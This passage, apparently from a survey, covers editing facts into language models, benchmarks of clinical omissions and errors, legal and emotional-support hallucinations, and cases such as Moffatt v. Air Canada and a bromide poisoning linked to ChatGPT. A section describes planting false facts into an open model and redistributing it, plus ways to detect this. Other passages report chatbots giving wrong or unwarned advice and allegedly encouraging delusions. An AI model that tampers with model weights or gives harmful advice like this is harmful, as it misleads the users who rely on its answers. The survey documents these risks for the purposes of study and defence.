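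An edit can also fail when the model reasons before answering. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, an edit names Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The reasoning model's output begins with "Dagobert?", then casts doubt on that name and arrives at Clovis I, a king of the Franks. The edit changed little beyond the first word of the output. Gao and colleagues measured the same effect in Qwen3 32B, using realistic updates such as a company's new chief executive. After AlphaEdit, the model recalled 96.5% of the new facts when it answered immediately, but 17.5% when it reasoned first. The second figure is more relevant because many current assistants reason before they answer.

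### Correcting real errors, and medical ones

Most editing benchmarks replace a true fact with a false one, which shows whether a method can change an answer but not whether it can fix a mistake. Huang and colleagues (2024) created HalluEditBench to address this, pointing out that earlier benchmarks hadn't confirmed that the model was wrong before the edit, so some "successful" edits may have changed nothing.

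Chen and colleagues applied the same principle to medicine. They took questions from two collections of professional medical exams and kept the ones that a model got wrong. They then edited in the correct answer and tested the model on the same question, on a new clinical scenario that used the same knowledge, and on an off-topic question that it had previously answered correctly. These are the results for single edits to Llama 3.1 8B, with one figure for each collection:

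| Method | Same question | New scenario | Off-topic questions still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.0% / 32.7% | 43.5% / 29.6% | 63.0% / 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 39.1% / 28.3% | 50.0% / 25.2% | 50.0% / 64.8% |
| GRACE | 34.8% / 36.0% | 21.7% / 29.2% | 76.1% / 80.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 47.8% / 43.9% | 32.6% / 31.2% | 76.1% / 86.7% |

No method corrected even half of the errors, and ROME turned more than a third of the correct off-topic answers into wrong ones. The results were somewhat better on Qwen2.5 7B, where AlphaEdit corrected 60% and 51%.

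The numbers are less precise than they look. The first figures in each pair are all consistent with a set of only 46 questions, so a 10-point difference is unremarkable. Exam questions are also harder than the clinic's edit, since many depend on understanding a mechanism, while the clinic has to change one number. The damage to off-topic answers is more worrying, because an edit that corrected the screening age but broke a warning about drug interactions would make the clinic's assistant more dangerous.

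### Teaching the fact through a story

Chen and colleagues blame the poor results partly on editing in a bare answer. They had the model explain the correct answer from a reference text, then used that explanation as the content of the edit. This improved performance by up to 11.3%.

Gao and colleagues go further and treat an update as something the model has to practice using. Their method has four steps:

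1. A language model writes a short background story around the new fact. For a new chief executive of McDonald's, it might cover the appointment and the people involved.
2. The model being updated recalls related old facts, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that need both, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
3. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers the questions with the story in its prompt.
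4. Another copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without the story.

The training minimizes the difference between the two copies' probabilities for a response $r$ to a question $q$, where $c$ is the story, $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ is the student:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big)$$

For the clinic, a training question might be "A patient at average risk turned 44 in March. When is the first bowel test due?"

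They tested the method on Qwen3 32B with two sets of facts. FictBio contains realistic updates, and a filtered part of MQuAKE contains implausible ones, such as Swedish becoming the official language of Japan. "Direct questions" below refers to a version of the training that uses the same stories but asks only for the new fact. The student can learn from the teacher's final answers alone or from its written reasoning as well. The table gives portability when the model reasons before it answers.

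| Training | Realistic updates | Implausible updates |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3.6% | 14.2% |
| Direct questions, final answers only | 92.0% | 41.8% |
| Direct questions, with reasoning | 44.4% | 60.8% |
| Multi-step questions, final answers only | 94.4% | 43.6% |
| Multi-step questions, with reasoning | 89.8% | 83.0% |

For realistic updates, multi-step questions improved accuracy by only about two points over direct questions. The gain was larger when a question depended on two or three new facts, with accuracy rising from 84.4% to 99.0%. The stories also seem to matter a great deal. When the researchers gave the teacher bare facts instead, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it had to accept the user's fact even if it conflicted with reality. The student then learned to treat the new fact as a temporary assumption.

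The model kept most of its unrelated knowledge. With the best training for each set, locality fell from 97.0% to 95.4% on the realistic updates and from 96.5% to 87.1% on the implausible ones. When the researchers made the updates in five batches, the model lost only a little of the earlier batches.

These results answer much of the criticism about portability, because they show that a model can reason with a new fact stored in its weights. But the method needs a story, a set of generated questions and a training run for every batch of updates, whereas the appeal of editing was that it took seconds. Gao and colleagues also report that conflicting updates over time remain unsolved, and that the updated models sometimes applied a new fact where it didn't belong. In a clinic, for example, a model might apply the starting age of 45 to a patient with Lynch syndrome.

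### Planting falsehoods

The same tools can write a false fact into a model as easily as a true one, and most of the experiments described here used false facts. Someone could alter an open model and share it under a familiar name. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the potential for misuse and suggest that their tests could help expose it, but they didn't try this.

Ordinary quality checks would probably miss a careful edit. After 100 AlphaEdit changes, nearly all of them to false answers, the reasoning model's mathematics score was within half a point of the original. Asking the model related questions about a suspicious fact is more promising, because Ma and colleagues' edited models often gave contradictory answers. But the questioner has to suspect the right fact, and unedited models also give contradictory answers.

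An edit is much easier to detect with access to the original model. Comparing the two sets of weights shows that something has changed, and often in which layers, but not which fact. A clinic that downloads an open model can compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer publishes. If even one weight is different, the codes won't match.

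## Error and harm in medical, legal and emotional-support use

Researchers score most checking and editing methods by how many false or unsupported statements they prevent. A wrong drug dose therefore counts the same as a wrong opening time. The score also doesn't measure whether the assistant left out something it should have mentioned, which may be the greater danger in a clinic.

### Harm from what a reply leaves out

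Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured potential harm directly with a benchmark of 100 clinical cases, which they revised in 2026. They based the cases on real electronic consultations, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic.

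Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 by how far its likely benefit outweighs its likely harm. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe.

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical search tools. They made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An imaginary adviser that recommends nothing was also scored, and it risked severe harm in 37% of cases. A fact-checking layer would find no errors in that adviser's output, because it never makes a false statement.

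The share of omissions is probably somewhat inflated. Wu and colleagues found that the language model grading the answers often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also involved counseling or follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might add unprompted. Physicians had picked the cases partly for their clinical significance, so the rates don't show how often ordinary use would harm patients. Still, omissions would remain a major source of harm unless the grader was wrong very often.

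Models differ in what they leave out. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, scores the harm from missing content on a scale of 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (advice that makes a risky activity less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five responses and Claude Opus averaged 0. In a scenario from a different group, GPT-5.2 averaged 0 and Opus averaged 1.2. A good overall score therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage of the subjects a clinic cares about.

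### Checking for required content

Suppose a 47-year-old patient writes, "I've noticed some blood when I go to the toilet. When does screening start?" The assistant replies, "Screening starts at 45 for adults at average risk. If a colonoscopy is normal, the next is due in ten years." The clinic's leaflet supports both statements, but screening is for people without symptoms, and this patient needs a doctor to investigate the bleeding soon.

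An ordinary checker can't catch this because it tests only whether the evidence $E$ entails each claim $c$ in the reply $y$. A checklist reverses the test. It starts from a list $R(x)$ of things that any reply to the question $x$ must contain, and tests whether the reply entails each of them:

$$\text{fact check: } E \models c \text{ for every } c \in C(y) \qquad\quad \text{checklist: } y \models r \text{ for every } r \in R(x)$$

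An empty reply passes the fact check because it contains no claims, but it fails any checklist with at least one item. The same entailment models can run both checks.

The clinic can also weight each item by the harm of leaving it out. NOHARM uses weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm, and gives half credit for an item that the answer covers partly. With $w_r$ as the weight of item $r$ and $s_r$ as its credit (0, ½ or 1), completeness is

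$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Suppose the clinic's list for this patient has three weighted items: get the bleeding checked promptly (24), ask about family history (8) and name a screening test (1). The reply gets half credit on family history for mentioning average risk and full credit for naming colonoscopy, so its recall is 5/33, or 0.15. Adding a sentence that tells the patient to see a doctor this week about the bleeding would raise recall to 29/33, or 0.88.

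Someone has to write the checklist. NOHARM's rubrics average about 42 actions per case, but a clinic could manage with far fewer because most of its questions recur and a single rule about bleeding covers many of them. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a jury of language models to rate harm, since physicians can't review everything. A jury could also help draft the checklist, but the checklist will lack any warning that all the models miss.

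Prompting a model to give a complete answer is less dependable. In NOHARM, such a prompt improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because their developers had already tuned the instructions.

Referring a reply to a person helps only if that person adds what is missing. In a randomized study, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each. The physicians wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. But they often left out GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's.

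### Faulty reasoning with the right facts

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. It counted a response as a hallucination if it was incorrect, illogical or unsupported in a way that could change a clinical decision. The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the seven general models and 51.3% for the four specialized for medicine. The published rank statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one.

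Differences in size and general ability could explain most of the gap between the general and medical groups, so the gap doesn't show that medical training does harm. The general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time, while the medical group included MedGemma, a family of fairly small open models.

Physicians who reviewed the remaining errors traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, rather than missing knowledge. *Clinical AI cough test exposes timeline reasoning failures* describes an error of this kind. Models attributed a dry cough to an ACE inhibitor, a blood-pressure drug known to cause one, although the timeline in the prompt ruled the drug out.

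Retrieval and knowledge editing both supply facts, so on these figures they would directly address only about a third of the remaining errors. A leaflet on ACE inhibitors would confirm that they can cause a dry cough, which might even make the mistake more likely. But supplied facts could also help prevent some of the other errors. For example, a page stating that the cough begins after the first dose could lead a model to compare the dates.

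Retrieval can fix the clinic's outdated screening age because the model is missing a fact. But even with the right figure in its prompt, a model can still miscalculate when a patient who turned 44 in March is due for a test. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped with such timing errors, significantly reducing hallucinations in 86.4% of the study's comparisons and raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.6% to over 97%. Editing medical facts into a model's weights fixed fewer than half of the errors in tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

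In NOHARM, the four clinical tools, which search medical articles and guidelines before answering, had the lowest rates of severe error. This suggests that retrieval may help, but the tools' developers also write detailed instructions for them, which may explain part of the result.

By contrast, a study in *Nature Medicine* found that the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI did worse than three general models on several medical benchmarks, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Spichak (2026) reports a heated dispute over the study in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. Its findings may differ from NOHARM's because many medical benchmarks test whether an answer is right, while NOHARM also tests whether the advice is complete.

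### Several agents on one case

Developers sometimes have several copies of a model work on a case together, hoping that each will catch the others' mistakes. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, tested this in October 2026 with four models and three clinical tasks. They compared a single model with three arrangements: a panel of three specialists with a moderator, a debate, and a hierarchy in which a second layer of agents reworks the first layer's answers. A separate model checked every claim in each system's written reasoning.

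The table gives the share of claims on medical exam questions that the references contradicted or could not confirm. Of 36 comparisons with a single model, 24 showed no clear change in hallucination, eight showed an increase and four, all from GPT-5.4-mini, showed a decrease.

| Model | Alone | Panel | Debate | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.7% | 32.6% | 35.1% | 32.5% |

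Collaboration improved task performance in 23 of the 36 comparisons, so a test that scored only final answers would have made collaboration look safer than it was.

The choice of model mattered much more than the number of agents. Going from three agents to seven changed almost nothing. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer for a team of Llama agents, the share of contradicted claims fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. The share was 4.2% when GPT-5.4-mini worked alone, so a clinic would do just as well to use it without the team.

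Jang and colleagues measured only what the systems stated, not what they omitted. Their panel's moderator discards any claim that only one specialist makes, which can remove a fabrication but could also remove a warning that the other two missed. Wu and colleagues, whose score includes omissions, got more favorable results by mixing models from different companies. Scores were 2.6 points higher when a model reviewed the work of another company's model than when it reviewed its own, though the choice of final reviewer mattered more. In Jang and colleagues' main test, every agent on a team was a copy of the same model, so the agents probably shared many of their errors.

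### Legal research tools

A model's legal knowledge can go out of date, as its medical knowledge can, because a court can overrule a case that the model learned as good law. In 2023 and 2024, vendors of legal research tools advertised RAG as the solution. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

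In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three AI legal research tools on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

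LexisNexis's promise may have been literally true, since it covered only the linked citations. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence beside it, or to one that is no longer good law. In answering a test question, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Magesh and colleagues point out that relevance in law depends on place and date as well as wording. A search program that matches text can easily rank the overruled case above current law.

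Those products are now more than two years old. Newer legal agents plan their work, search in several steps and call other tools. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the common ReAct framework, made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs.

This doesn't mean that legal AI has become worse since 2024. Zhou and colleagues kept most fixed-answer questions only if six other models had failed them on all four attempts. They also checked all of an agent's work for 27 types of error, including ignored exceptions and dropped facts, so a single slip in a long run counts against it. Fan and colleagues' legal questions are a better guide to ordinary use. On those, the leading models with web search got about a third of their claims wrong.

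The more troubling result is that, on questions with a definite answer, an average of 68% of the correct runs still contained a legal error in their reasoning, such as a misstated rule or a real statute wrongly applied. This may never affect someone who needs only a yes or no, but a lawyer who copies the reasoning into a brief also copies the error.

### Tools in emotional support

A chatbot that comforts someone after a breakup makes fewer checkable claims, but it can still invent details, such as a quiet café nearby that doesn't exist. In *TEA-Bench*, Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in 81 emotional-support scenarios with a simulated user. They tested each model with and without 31 tools for looking up information such as the weather, nearby places and local news.

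A reply counted as a hallucination if it contained a factual detail that neither the user nor a tool had supplied. General encouragement and common-sense advice didn't count. For five of the models, the table shows what share of the replies with factual content were hallucinations.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 71% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 21% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 62% | 58% |
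| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11% | 7% |

All nine models improved, though some only slightly. The test somewhat favors tools because it measures whether a detail is traceable, not whether it is true. But some of the improvement is surely real, since a model without the user's location has no basis for naming a nearby café.

Training on good examples was less reliable than providing tools. Sui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on high-scoring conversations in which they had detected no hallucinations. The fine-tuned model's hallucination rate was 4.6% on the scenarios used in training but 24.4% on new ones.

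TEA-Bench doesn't cover the worst things that can go wrong in emotional support. One of its five quality scores rises when the user accepts the assistant's suggestions, so an assistant that talked someone into stopping their medication could score well on it. No score measures whether the assistant agrees with a delusion or fails to mention a crisis line.

### When someone acts on the answer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot said a traveler could claim a reduced bereavement fare after the trip by applying "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". According to the law firm Lerners, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out retroactive claims. Moffatt didn't open the page and learned of this rule later from airline employees.

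Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) gives the damages as $650.88.

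The link to the correct policy did not protect the airline. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal held that customers can't be expected to check one part of a website against another. A clinic that links its leaflet below a wrong answer could also be held liable. A fact-checking layer should have caught the airline's error, because the linked page contradicted the reply.

The decision is a limited precedent because it came from a tribunal, not a court, and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The chatbot may not even have used a language model, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of that month. This would make little difference to the reasoning, which concerns the company's responsibility for its website.

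*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He went to an emergency department convinced that a neighbor was poisoning him, and spent three weeks in the hospital with bromide poisoning.

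The physicians had no access to the conversation, so they could not verify what ChatGPT had told him or whether it had included a warning. They could only infer from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

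Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so a checker could well have passed that answer as true. A checklist that required a safety warning for any chemical a user might swallow would have been more likely to stop it.

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety on October 14, 2026, after Florida had sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

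These are allegations, and the company disputes how they portray its product. If they are accurate, better fact-checking would address only some of them. A checker with good medical sources might stop dangerous medical advice, but a reply that fails to discourage suicide may contain no false statements.
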